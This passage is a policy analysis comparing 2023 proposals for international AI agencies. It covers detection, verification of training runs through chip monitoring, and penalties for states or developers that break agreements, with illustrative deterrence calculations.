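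Both precedents rely on governments to impose penalties. Governments enforce aviation standards by barring airlines from countries that fall short, while the IAEA leaves any serious penalty to the UN Security Council. Choosing the IAEA model would therefore have settled who detects a breach, but a permanent member of the Council could still have vetoed any serious penalty.

Making the agency a non-profit would also make inspection harder. A non-profit has no right of entry unless governments or companies grant it, and Marcus and Reuel expected any solution to need the support of both. A company that had helped set up the agency could presumably stop cooperating after an inspection went badly.

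In their defence, much of the work they described involved problems that nobody knew how to solve. They pointed out that there was no way to make sure ChatGPT judged job applicants without bias. It would make little sense to punish a developer for missing a standard that no developer can meet or nobody can measure. An agency like this would need researchers before inspectors. This defence doesn't cover the hypothetical case of a firm that secretly trains a model above a compute threshold, because that rule is clear and the firm could have obeyed it.

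Marcus repeated the proposal after his Senate testimony, in BBC Science Focus' *The threat of AI is real*. By then he openly worried that companies would not stand by their commitments to transparency "when push comes to shove", and noted that Altman had briefly threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the EU's AI rules. He called for "both carrots and sticks", and wanted governments to approve AI models before large-scale deployment, as they approve medicines, and to compel companies to disclose their data and cooperate with independent investigators.

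These are national powers, like the licences that Altman and Microsoft favoured. Marcus listed the global agency separately. Its job was to make sure the rules served the public as well as the companies, and he gave it no power to compel anyone. Reuel, however, joined Trager and his co-authors that August in a design that included a way for states to enforce the rules.

### Chowdhury, Hogarth and the case for monitoring

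In *Wired* in April, Rumman Chowdhury, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, called for a global body for generative AI. According to the Center's *AI desperately needs global oversight* (2023), she argued that no government, academic group or civil society group could handle the disruption, and that no corporation was willing or able to. If she is right about the scale of the problem, one government's fines would not be enough either. The body would need its own penalties, or several governments prepared to act together.

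Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, proposed a different kind of institution in the *Financial Times* the same month. *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* supported significant government regulation and a plan to turn the leading companies into an organisation like CERN, the European physics laboratory that more than twenty governments run together. Hogarth disclosed that he owned a small stake in Anthropic, which he said was locked in the same race as its competitors.

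If governments employ the researchers and own the computers at a shared laboratory, they can see what goes on inside without sending inspectors. The violation to worry about is then a large training run somewhere else. CERN is no model for preventing one, since it has no power to stop physicists from building a rival accelerator.

Hogarth did identify a way for governments to act. *The world's very big AI test* (Wright, 2023) quotes him as saying that many laboratories were still waiting for the chips they needed for their next models, which might use a hundred times as much computation as the largest then in use. Governments therefore had until the end of 2023 to take control "by regulating access to frontier hardware". Withholding chips works both before and after a breach, and a government can do it without a UN vote. It does much less to a developer that already has the chips, and the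 leading developers have now had three years to buy them.

Robert Wright, the journalist who writes the Nonzero newsletter, argued that countries need an agreement. Harm from AI can cross borders, so every country benefits if all of them hold back, but each fears falling behind if it holds back alone. Wright called reliable monitoring a prerequisite for an effective agreement and thought it feasible for large training runs because they use so much computing power for so long.

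Monitoring can sometimes hold an agreement together without any formal penalty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two countries each gain 3 a year while both hold back. If one secretly races ahead, it gains 4 a year, and if both race, they gain 2 each. Over ten years, a country that keeps the agreement gains 30. A country that cheats and is found out after two years gains 8 before its rival starts racing too, then 16 over the next eight years. Its total is 24, less than if it had kept the agreement. If the rival needs six years to find out, the cheat gains 24 and then 8, or 32 in all. With these numbers, monitoring alone is enough if it exposes a cheat in less than five years.

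The calculation assumes that the cheat loses its advantage once its rival joins the race. If a two-year lead in AI is permanent, the cheat keeps gaining 4 a year and ends with 40, however soon its rival finds out. So if the first country to build very advanced AI will stay ahead, monitoring is probably not enough.

### Bremmer and Suleyman's stability board

Of these writers, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) proposed the strongest powers for an international body, in their *Foreign Affairs* essay *The AI power paradox*. Ian Bremmer heads Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, was then chief executive of Inflection AI. They argued that nuclear arms control was a poor model for AI, because private companies control the technology and an AI model is far easier to copy than a bomb.

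They wanted rules without gaps, since one dangerous model from one badly governed country could harm everyone. They also wanted joining to be easy and leaving to be "costly enough to deter noncompliance". This is close to the condition for deterrence in the earlier toy calculation, but they did not say what the penalty would be or who would impose it. A penalty for leaving also affects only members that would otherwise leave, so a state that stays in and cheats faces no penalty until somebody finds it in breach.

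Bremmer and Suleyman proposed at least three institutions. A scientific panel, modelled on the UN's climate panel, would assess risks and advise governments. A second would manage the rivalry between the United States and China, with "guardrails proposed and policed by a third party". Monitoring would focus on advanced chips and data centres. They did not name the third party, and it is hard to think of one that could punish either country. It could probably detect and announce a breach, leaving the other country to decide how to respond.

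The third institution, a Geotechnology Stability Board, would respond to crises. If someone uploaded an extremely dangerous model, the board would have the authority to take it down or to direct national authorities to do so. Bremmer and Suleyman therefore specified both who would act and what they would do. Neither depends on the Security Council, which they did not mention.

Bremmer and Suleyman modeled this board on the Financial Stability Board, where central banks, finance ministries and regulators coordinate against financial crises. It cannot order a government to do anything, and its charter creates no legal obligations. Governments would have to give the AI board much more power than they gave the Financial Stability Board. Bremmer and Suleyman also wrote that states should always keep the final say over policy. Perhaps they meant that governments would write the rules and the AI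 board would apply them to particular models, but they did not explain what would happen if a government ignored the board's instruction.

A removal order could also come too late, because thousands of people might have their own copies of a model before the board ordered one website to take it down. Bremmer and Suleyman themselves pointed out that Meta's Llama model leaked onto the internet within days of its launch, and that governments can do little to stop a trained model from spreading. An order would work better against a company that offers a model only through its own servers, because the company can switch it off.

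### Kissinger and Allison's objection to a world body

In October, *Foreign Affairs* also published *The Path to AI Arms Control*, by Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard. Kissinger and Allison (2023) argued that Marcus's global body repeated a type of proposal that had failed in the nuclear era, because it would require leading states to "subordinate their own sovereignty". They made the same complaint about Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause and Eliezer Yudkowsky's call for a ban.

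This is a fair objection to an agency that could overrule the United States or China. It applies less to Marcus and Reuel, whose aviation model would let every country make its own laws. Kissinger and Allison also ended by recommending something similar. Presidents Biden and Xi would meet, American and Chinese scientists would advise them, and countries with advanced AI programmes would negotiate a framework, "along with an international agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency". They described the agency in only half a sentence and did not mention inspectors, findings of violations or penalties.

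Their essay mentions the Security Council only in describing Baruch's 1946 plan, under which the United States would have shared its nuclear secrets with the Council's other members. It does not suggest a role for the Council in AI.

Kissinger and Allison discussed at length how to make a threat work. They wrote that deterrence means threatening losses out of proportion to any benefit, and that it requires both the means and the will to respond. In the toy calculation, the means determine the loss $L$ and the will determines the chance $p_c$ that the loss follows. Kissinger and Allison applied deterrence to nuclear attack but never to a broken AI agreement. They also thought AI harder to verify than nuclear weapons, which are physical objects that inspectors can count.

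Their account of the NPT's history suggests an answer they did not spell out. They stressed that Washington and Moscow, though rivals, both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and that this shared interest led to the NPT. A similar AI agency might exempt the United States and China, as the NPT exempts the recognised nuclear powers from full safeguards, and have the two countries jointly enforce the rules on everyone else. That would be easier to enforce than most alternatives, but it would leave out nearly all frontier AI.

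This partnership would also need China's agreement. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* doubts that Washington could persuade Beijing to help build such a system while American export controls were aimed at China. Chatham House (2023) had objected more broadly in June that nuclear technology and AI were too different for the nuclear model to work well.

### Yudkowsky's airstrike

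Yudkowsky did not propose an agency, but he did name a consequence for violations. He leads research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believes that superhuman AI will kill everyone if anyone builds it under present conditions. His *TIME* article of 29 March 2023, *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), responded to an open letter that had called for a six-month pause. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Countries would shut down their large clusters of GPUs (the chips that train AI), limit the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the limit over time. They would also track every GPU sold and make agreements to stop the work from moving abroad.

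Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in TIME for an international ban on large AI training runs. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, he wrote, governments should fear war less than a violation of the ban and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs.

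Yudkowsky's proposed strike is meant for a country that has not joined the agreement, so it isn't strictly a penalty for noncompliance. He did not say what should happen to a member that cheats, although "rogue" could cover one. The strike is also preventive, because bombing a cluster before training finishes leaves no model to copy. This avoids the copying problem with Bremmer and Suleyman's takedown orders.

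Press coverage focused on the threat of war. Vice's *AI theorist says nuclear war preferable to developing advanced AI* said Yudkowsky was asking readers to fear a hypothetical catastrophe more than the nuclear war his policy was likely to cause. Futurism summarised his position as shutting AI down "by any means necessary", which is broader than anything he wrote about airstrikes by governments.

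The more careful arguments were on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many readers already worried about AI. One commenter on *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* objected that the proposal went well beyond an enforceable treaty, because it would also threaten countries that hadn't signed. Another replied that a country outside the Biological Weapons Convention might also expect retaliation if it openly flouted the treaty, and that governments would try diplomacy and economic sanctions before using force. A third thought the plan reasonable for someone who was 99 per cent sure of disaster, but "absolutely insane" for someone who, like the commenter, put the chance below 20 per cent.

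Yudkowsky answered on Twitter that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons. He meant the nuclear risk that a country might retaliate after a conventional strike. He accepted that most agreements bind only their members and that a threat against non-members would be extraordinary, but cited as a precedent Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak, a reactor that Iraq was building. A reader of a repost of *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* disputed this because no treaty had authorised that attack. The reader knew of no treaty that permits force against a non-member that has not attacked first.

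The UN Charter allows a state to use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. In 1981 the Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing an Iraqi nuclear reactor. Yudkowsky did not mention the Council, but without its authorisation his coalition would have to justify an attack on a data centre as self-defence.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2026 in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He explained that he had named the airstrike partly because "some treaties aren't real and actually enforced", and this one had to be. He also wanted every country to know in advance what would trigger force, so that none would start a war by misreading a polite warning. In his example, North Korea steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. The United States and China would first tell it to shut the site down, and would destroy the site with conventional weapons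 only if diplomacy failed.

This is much clearer than anything in the other op-eds about what a violator should expect, but it includes no step for establishing that a violation has occurred. Nobody inspects the data centre or votes on the evidence, so a mistaken intelligence report could start a war. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that it turned out not to have, while the IAEA was reporting that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The threat is also least believable against the countries that matter most, since no coalition is likely to bomb a data centre in Texas and very few governments would risk bombing one in China.

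| Proposal | Who would detect a breach | Who would act | Consequence named | Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus and Reuel | The agency, if it followed the IAEA | Left open | None for a state or developer | Not mentioned |
| Bremmer and Suleyman | An unnamed third party, for the US and China | A stability board or national authorities | Removal of a dangerous model; an unspecified cost for leaving | Not mentioned |
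| Kissinger and Allison | Left open | Left open | None | Only in the history of the 1946 plan |
| Yudkowsky | Intelligence services, helped by tracking chips | Allied governments | Airstrike on a data centre | Not mentioned |

### Too much punishment, or none

The Reason Foundation, an American libertarian think tank, objected that Marcus and Reuel's agency would be too powerful. Its piece *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* warns that the agency's experts would decide what counts as misinformation and that people found to have spread it would be "penalized". The piece compares the agency to the Disinformation Governance Board, which the Biden administration announced in 2022 and soon disbanded.

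The same article concedes that penalties would come from "government actors, not the IAAI itself". It argues that a president or king who wanted to silence critics could cite the agency's verdict and claim that neutral experts had made the decision. This could happen even if the agency had no power of its own, but it would be an abuse of advice by a government that can already punish its citizens. The argument gives no reason to think that the agency could punish a government, or a company whose government protects it.

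Marcus and Reuel's text supports the objection that their agency could not punish anyone. They gave it research and advisory roles, and perhaps inspections, but no penalties to impose. Kissinger and Allison gave their agency even fewer powers. The Reason Foundation's fear applies better to the proposal by Bremmer and Suleyman, who accepted that "some level of online censorship will be necessary" and wanted a board that could remove a model from the internet. They described no hearing or appeal for the person who had uploaded it.

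The Reason Foundation also asked who would sign the agreement and what inspectors would inspect, given that huge numbers of people use generative AI for purposes nobody can list in advance. This is a serious problem for an agency that polices misinformation or biased hiring, but a much smaller one for a rule about the largest training runs, because only a handful of companies can afford such runs.

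## Academic designs that stop at monitoring

Researchers who designed AI agencies in 2023 had far more room than the op-ed writers to explain what should happen to a violator. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) is one of the fullest designs, but it still stops at monitoring. Three of its eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind, one worked at OpenAI and another was a contractor for OpenAI, so nearly half had ties to companies that the new institutions would oversee. Others, such as Duncan Snidal and Allison Carnegie, were political scientists who study international organisations, so someone in the group had probably thought about cheating.

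### Four institutions and eight functions

Ho and colleagues describe four possible institutions. One, the Commission on Frontier AI, would bring experts together to assess the opportunities and risks of advanced AI, much as the UN's climate panel does for global warming. They suggest that, like the panel, it aim to inform policy without prescribing it. Because the commission would make no rules that anyone could violate, it needs no noncompliance provision. Its likely problems are scientific and political. Little research on the risks of advanced AI existed in 2023, whereas the climate panel's latest assessment drew on 14,000 papers, and governments might nominate experts who would defend national interests.

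Two of the other institutions would not make rules either. A Frontier AI Collaborative would build or buy advanced AI and share it with countries that commercial developers neglect, and an AI Safety Project would give safety researchers computing power and access to models. The remaining institution, the Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set standards, help governments and possibly monitor.

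The paper derives these institutions from a list of eight functions. Four concern research and the spread of technology, and the other four come under the heading "International Rulemaking and Enforcement". The paper marks which of several goals each function would serve, and the table shows the marks for the two goals that concern risk.

| Function | What it involves | Safe development and use | Geopolitical risk |
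|---|---|---|---|
| Set safety norms and standards | Guidelines on how to develop, deploy and regulate AI | Yes | No |
| Support implementation | Help in applying the guidelines | Yes | No |
| Monitor compliance | Audits, evaluations, certificates and licences | Maybe | Yes |
| Control inputs | Managing or monitoring models, computing power and data | Maybe | Yes |

None of the four functions is a response to a breach. Standards define what counts as a breach, and support helps governments that are willing to comply but lack the means. Monitoring can reveal a breach, but the list assigns nobody to make a finding of noncompliance. Controlling inputs makes dangerous projects harder for everyone, including developers that have broken no rule. As an existing example, the paper cites the American, Japanese and Dutch export controls that keep certain chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Those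 controls apply whether or not China breaks an AI agreement.

The last two functions could provide penalties. An organisation that issues licences could cancel them, and one that controls the supply of chips could stop deliveries to a violator. Ho and colleagues do not propose either penalty, and they do not mention referral to the Security Council.

The paper calls its list "not exhaustive" and presents the four institutions as models to compare, not as recommendations to governments. It would be unfair to expect treaty clauses from such a survey, but a reader who sees "Enforcement" in the heading will probably assume that at least one function under it involves penalizing someone.

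### From self-reports to inspections of data centres

The paper is more specific about monitoring. In the least intrusive option, states would report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change, and might register large training runs. A more intrusive organisation would audit states, checking that each had adopted good regulations and sometimes that it enforced them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, already works this way, as do the UN agencies for aviation and shipping. In the most intrusive option, inspectors would look for large data centres and enter them, an approach the paper compares in part to IAEA safeguards.

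Self-reporting would miss the secret training run in the earlier hypothetical, because the firm hid it from its own government. An audit of the state would probably miss it too, since the auditors would find a proper law and a working regulator. Only inspectors in the data centre would have a good chance of discovering the run.

The authors also think this kind of monitoring is the hardest to obtain. They warn that states will find it harder to agree to more intrusive monitoring, and they expect great difficulty across major geopolitical divides. They are more hopeful about agreements between smaller rival powers, although most frontier AI comes from the United States and China.

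The precedents also differ in what happens after monitors find a problem. The Paris Agreement has a compliance committee, but the treaty requires it to be "non-punitive". The FATF publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere may then charge those countries more or refuse their business. The IAEA's Board can refer a case to the Security Council. An AI organisation that copied any of these bodies' inspections would still have to decide what consequences should follow a violation.

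Ho and colleagues observe that many states outside the FATF adopt its standards because they see doing so as in their interest. Staying off the FATF's lists is presumably a large part of that interest, so the example supports the case for stating a consequence for violations more than Ho and colleagues acknowledge.

### Rewards for joining

"International Institutions for Advanced AI" discusses incentives for states to join its proposed governance organisation. The organisation might offer money and technical help. It could also make participation a condition of access to computing resources or to AI technology, perhaps from the Frontier AI Collaborative. States might also restrict imports of AI from countries that the organisation had not certified.

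These measures make it costly to stay outside. Their effect on a member that cheats depends on whether somebody takes the benefits away. Suppose that access is worth $V$ to a state and that keeping the rules costs it $K$. A state that intends to be honest gains by joining if

$$V > K$$

Once inside, the state could keep its access and save $K$ by cheating. Inspectors catch it with probability $p_d$, and if they do, it loses its access with probability $p_c$. Obeying the rules is then the better choice only if

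$$p_d \times p_c \times V > K$$

This is the earlier condition for deterrence, with lost access as the loss and the avoided cost of compliance as the gain. The two conditions are the same only if every cheat loses its access. If, for illustration, $V$ is 6 and $K$ is 4, an honest state would join. It would keep obeying only if it believed that the chance of losing access for cheating was more than two in three. If inspectors caught nine cheats in ten, it would have to believe that a caught cheat had more than a 74 per cent chance of losing access.

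Ho and colleagues give such a state little to base that estimate on, because they do not explain who would withdraw access or cancel a certificate, what evidence would be needed, or whether the accused state could vote on the decision.

A supplier also cannot take back chips it has delivered or a model that a member has copied. A country that can supply itself would lose little if supplies were cut off, as with the IAEA's power to suspend assistance.

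"International Institutions for Advanced AI" comes closest to discussing bad conduct by members in its section on the Collaborative. It suggests that the Collaborative may have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or admit only states that have joined a governance regime. Both are tests for admission, so dealing with a member that later changed its behaviour would require a different procedure.

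The authors explicitly discuss cheating only as a reason why states might refuse to sign. They expect some states to hold back from high-stakes agreements, such as arms control treaties on AI, out of "fear of clandestine noncompliance by other states", and governments to worry that inspectors will steal state secrets. Their answers are mostly technical. Advanced AI needs so much computing power that large projects may be easy to track, and automated monitoring could examine a training run without exposing its contents. They concede that states always find verification hard to negotiate, and cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a case where the attempt failed.

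Better monitoring removes only part of this fear. A government that suspects a rival of running a secret project wants to learn of it in time, but it also wants to know what it could do next. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the paper cites for its difficult negotiations over verification, covers both detection and response. Article XII allows members to suspend a violator's rights, recommend collective measures against it, and bring grave cases to the UN. In 2021 the members used this article to suspend Syria's voting rights.

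### What a literature review counted as enforcement

In *International AI Institutions* (September 2023), Maas and Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models. They placed the Advanced AI Governance Organization under both "coordination of policy and regulation" and "enforcement of standards or restrictions".

Maas and Villalobos define the purpose of the enforcement model as preventing the production, spread or irresponsible deployment of a dangerous technology. They list bans, non-proliferation regimes, export-control lists, monitoring, licences and registers of important materials as its mechanisms, along with measures by which rivals reassure each other, such as sharing information. A licensing body or an export-control list could be used to punish a violator, but Maas and Villalobos do not treat the response to a breach as a separate function.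 They use "enforcement" for all efforts to restrict a technology, which is common in this literature and makes a missing penalty easy to overlook.

The categories are a poor guide to who proposed a penalty. OpenAI named no penalty, but its authority is listed under enforcement. The proposal by Trager and his co-authors is listed under coordination, although it would have states put up trade barriers against uncertified countries.

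Maas and Villalobos also place Rumman Chowdhury's *Wired* proposal under coordination, yet they quote her as wanting a body with "the authority to enforce its decisions", including the power to halt the use of a generative AI model. Halting a model would be a real penalty for its developer, though the quotation does not explain how the body would overcome a government that protected the developer. Three months after her article, Chowdhury and ten co-authors published *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, which includes no such power. Perhaps her co-authors disagreed with it, or a survey of options was the wrong place for it.

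A few of the proposals in the review go beyond monitoring. Gutierrez proposes a secretariat that would issue "red notices" about dangerous AI systems, modelled on Interpol's alerts, and an arbitration board where developers and member states could contest them. The notices would be close to findings of noncompliance, with a right of appeal that most of the op-eds lacked. They would serve as public warnings, and each government would decide how to respond. An older proposal by Nindler would, in extreme cases, back an AI agency with force authorised by the Security Council.

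The critics Maas and Villalobos cite mostly dispute the comparison with nuclear weapons. Some doubt that inspectors can safeguard AI systems the way they safeguard uranium. Drexel and Depp argue that states would be very unlikely to accept such intense oversight. Others point out that the IAEA grew slowly, opening in 1957 and gaining its broader inspection powers only in 1997. Maas and Villalobos also note that an agency of this kind depends on supporting treaties and on incentives to take part. Of these criticisms, this last one comes closest to addressing what the agency could do to a state it caught in violation.

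### Catching a hidden training run

The most technical papers of 2023 dealt with detection. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) designed a system for finding large training runs that break an agreed rule. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) Specialised AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory and a digital fingerprint of that snapshot. Developers would keep a record of how they trained each model. Inspectors would pick chips at random, ask for the training record that matches each fingerprint, and repeat small parts of the training to check that the record was genuine. Governments would also track chips from the factory onward to prevent secret stockpiles.

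Shavit works out how many chips inspectors would have to check. Suppose that a training run needs $H$ operations, that each chip performs $a$ operations a day, and that the run lasts $T$ days. It then occupies at least $H/(aT)$ chips. If there are $C$ chips in all and each saves an average of $f$ snapshots a day, the probability that one randomly chosen chip gives the run away is

$$p_1 = \frac{H}{aTC}\left(1 - e^{-fT}\right)$$

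The fraction is the chance that the chip took part, and the bracket is the chance that it saved a snapshot while doing so. If inspectors check $s$ chips during the run, they catch it with probability

$$p_d = 1 - (1 - p_1)^s$$

He applies this to a run of about $10^{25}$ operations hidden among ten million chips. The run would occupy about 1,270 of them for thirty days, and roughly one check in 8,300 would expose it. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting it, inspectors would have to check about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year. If one inspector can check a thousand chips a year, the job would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

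These estimates are for a system that does not exist. Shavit acknowledges that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, that some chips would need exemptions because they do other work, and that nobody yet has a fully reliable way to expose a forged training record. Training runs have grown since 2023, which makes the largest ones easier to find, but the number of chips has grown too.

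The system would work well in the hypothetical case. That firm recorded one long run as several dozen small jobs, a trick that Shavit anticipates. He would require developers to start every run from random weights that inspectors can recreate, so a job that secretly continued an earlier one would fail the check. His guarantee covers runs at least twice the limit, and the firm's run was three times the limit.

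Shavit writes in his abstract that governments may need to "enforce" rules within their own borders, and that countries may need to "verify" each other's compliance. In the body of the paper, domestic regulators can impose civil and criminal penalties on an organisation that breaks the rules, but he sets out no response to breaches between countries. He does say that refusing to cooperate would be a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit, which fills one of the gaps in OpenAI's proposal. But he calls the framework "fundamentally non-coercive" and relies on every party wanting to live in a world where nobody breaks the rules.

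Even with a 90 per cent detection rate, deterrence would depend on the chance of a consequence, as in the first toy calculation. Timing also matters, because the basic design catches a run within a month after it ends, when the developer may already have copied the model. Shavit's paper does not cover the control of trained models. He notes that inspectors could catch a run before it finished by looking for smaller runs. This would take more inspections, but it would give an enforcer a chance to stop the run.

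In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) asked whether states had managed verification problems as hard as those AI treaties would pose. He concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems for AI would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had overcome. The lessons for AI in his summary concern secrecy, cost, and the lack of legal precedents. He states that his study is limited to verification.

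For nuclear weapons, he does address the step after detection, writing that once the IAEA has reported a case to the UN, "it is up to states to decide what to do." He also suggests that an IAEA investigation can be useful even when a spy agency already knows about a secret site, because other governments may distrust the agency but believe the inspectors.

One of Baker's cases shows what can follow a breach when a treaty has only two main parties. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned, and five years later the United States withdrew. Baker tentatively counts this as a success for American monitoring. He is probably right about detection, but Russia kept the missile and the treaty ended.

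### Help or punishment

A design that stops at monitoring may still be enough if most violators do not intend to cheat. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes made the best-known case for this view in their 1993 article "On Compliance". They argued that states usually mean to keep the treaties they sign, and that most breaches happen because the text is ambiguous or a government lacks the money, staff or skill to do what it promised. Sanctions do not solve either problem, so they recommended clearer rules, open reporting, talks to settle disputes, and practical help.

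Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was generally good and that states had achieved it with little attention to enforcement. But they thought it dangerous to conclude that future treaties could do without enforcement. States often sign treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway, so a good record may show only that the promises were easy to keep. Downs and colleagues measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. A deeper treaty gives each state more to gain by cheating, so it needs a stronger punishment to deter it.

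Baker describes a treaty that illustrates their point. In 2002 the United States and Russia agreed to limit their deployed nuclear warheads, but the treaty had no verification measures of its own. American intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently verify Russian compliance on their own, but they expected Russia to comply because its arsenal was expensive to maintain. The limits officially applied for a single day. Even perfect compliance with such a treaty would be very weak evidence that Russia would keep a promise that went against its interests.

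The Advanced AI Governance Organization is close to what Chayes and Chayes would recommend, and its approach would be right for many breaches. A small country may have no official who can test an AI model. Two governments may honestly disagree about whether further training of an old model counts as a new training run. Technical help might solve the first problem and a better definition the second, while punishment would achieve little in either case.

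Downs and colleagues' argument fits an AI race better than the argument for helping violators comply. The firm in the hypothetical case understood the limit and could have obeyed it, but it hid the run because a more powerful model was valuable. A rule that really slows the leading developers is deep in the sense that Downs and colleagues use, and a country that breaks it could gain a military or commercial lead.

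Baker assumes that, without effective verification, states would face either a prisoner's dilemma or an "assurance game" with little trust, though not everyone would accept this description of the race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating, no matter what the other does. In an assurance game, each side prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will too. The next table gives invented payoffs to one country in a single round.

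| This country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race, if winning is dangerous for the winner too | 3 | 2 |
| Race, if the winner gains a safe advantage | 5 | 2 |

Let $r$ be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth $4r$ on average. If winning is dangerous, racing is worth $3r + 2(1-r)$, so the country should hold back whenever $r$ is above two thirds. Good monitoring could make the country that confident in its rival without any penalty. If the winner gains a safe advantage, racing is worth $5r + 2(1-r)$, which is always more than $4r$. Then, even if the country is certain that its rival will hold back, only a penalty or the prospect of losing the benefits of future cooperation can make holding back worthwhile.

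Shavit leans toward the more hopeful version. He suggests that rivals might all prefer to test their models more, or to give up especially dangerous ones, but cut corners because they cannot check on each other. Yudkowsky's belief that superhuman AI would kill its makers along with everyone else leads to the same payoffs, at least for governments that share it. A government that expects AI to win wars for it will see a prisoner's dilemma, and one such government is enough to undermine an agreement that relies on trust.

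Starting without penalties may also be more practical, because states might refuse to join a system that threatens them. Baker found that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones, and he recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI that governments can expand later. The IAEA's history supports this for inspections. After Iraq came close to building a bomb in secret facilities, governments gave the agency a new model agreement in 1997 that lets inspectors look well beyond declared sites. But the penalties in the agency's Statute are still the ones that diplomats agreed on in 1956.

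## Enforcement by states through trade restrictions

In August 2023, a month after Ho and colleagues published their survey, three of its authors co-wrote a proposal that does include a penalty. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states. Certified states would restrict trade with uncertified ones. Under this arrangement, which Trager and colleagues call conditional market access, a state could trade freely in AI products, and in the things needed to make them, only while it held a certificate.

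The IAIO report had twelve authors, two of whom worked at Microsoft, and several had also worked on the other papers. Robert Trager, Lewis Ho and Allison Carnegie had worked on the July paper. Anka Reuel had written the *Economist* op-ed with Gary Marcus, and José Jaime Villalobos was about to publish the literature review with Maas. The op-ed, the July survey and the IAIO report are therefore not three independent opinions. The overlap also suggests that the July paper lacked a penalty because it was a survey, since some of its authors proposed one within weeks.

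### From a firm's licence to a state's certificate

The IAIO would first write minimum standards with national regulators and companies. Trager and colleagues wanted these to begin with threats to public safety, because governments disagree less about those than about issues such as privacy.

Each state would then put the standards into its own law and have a regulator apply them. The paper sketches a system with three licences. A developer would need one for any model trained with more than about $10^{24}$ operations, a tenth of the run in Shavit's calculation, and would have to tell the regulator beforehand about its data, methods and hardware. The company would need a second, which would depend on its security and its record of obeying the rules. Data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would need the third. They would have to account for every such chip they bought, report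 customers who train frontier models, and refuse computing power to anyone without a licence.

Next, the IAIO would audit the state to check that it had passed the right laws and that its regulator could reliably enforce them. The FATF similarly rates countries' efforts against money laundering on 11 practical outcomes as well as on their legislation. The IAIO would refuse to certify a state that failed the audit, and a certified state would have to stay in compliance to keep its certificate.

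The other states would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They could also stop exporting chips, models and other inputs to those states.

If a firm broke the rules, its home government could fine it or take away its licence. Other governments would use their own laws to restrict trade with a country that failed to police its firms. The IAIO would not punish anyone directly. Small countries could ask it to inspect their firms, but the home state would still impose any legal penalty.

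This arrangement works well in the case of the hypothetical firm that secretly trained a model with three times the permitted computation. If the national regulator catches and punishes the firm, the system has worked and the state keeps its certificate. If the government protects the firm, the whole country can lose access to foreign markets. Other AI companies there would then suffer for a violation they had no part in. That is unfair to them, but it gives them a strong reason to complain to their government.

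Detection is weaker because IAIO auditors would examine the regulator and would normally have no right to enter the data centre, so a government could probably hide the run from them. Trager and colleagues accepted this weakness because they feared that international inspectors in the leading laboratories would learn technical secrets and spread them. They suggested that states could monitor foreign firms themselves, and that a registry of specialised chips would give the IAIO an independent source of information.

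The paper also gives little detail on how the IAIO would find a state noncompliant. It discusses at length who should sit on the IAIO's board, and suggests reserving seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. But it does not specify what majority could withdraw a certificate, how long a state would have to correct a problem, or whether the state could appeal. With reserved seats, the United States and China would probably help to judge their own cases.

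### Choosing to restrict trade, or having to

Trade restrictions also cost the countries that impose them. If France stops buying AI products from a decertified state, French companies pay more or go without, while every other member benefits from the pressure. This creates what economists call a free-rider problem, in which each government would like the others to impose the restrictions and often nobody does much.

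*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack 2024), a set of slides on the proposal, describes a "basic" and a "strong" version of enforcement. In the basic version, each participating country chooses whether to restrict trade. In the strong version, a country must write the restrictions into its own law before it can get a certificate. A government that kept trading with a decertified state would then break the IAIO's standards and could lose its own certificate.

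Trager and colleagues argue that the strong version reverses the free-rider problem "to some extent". Governments normally have to act together to punish a violator, but with the bans already in national law, they would have to act together to avoid punishing one, by changing the international rules. As with the snapback of sanctions on Iran, governments would agree on the consequence before anyone broke the rules.

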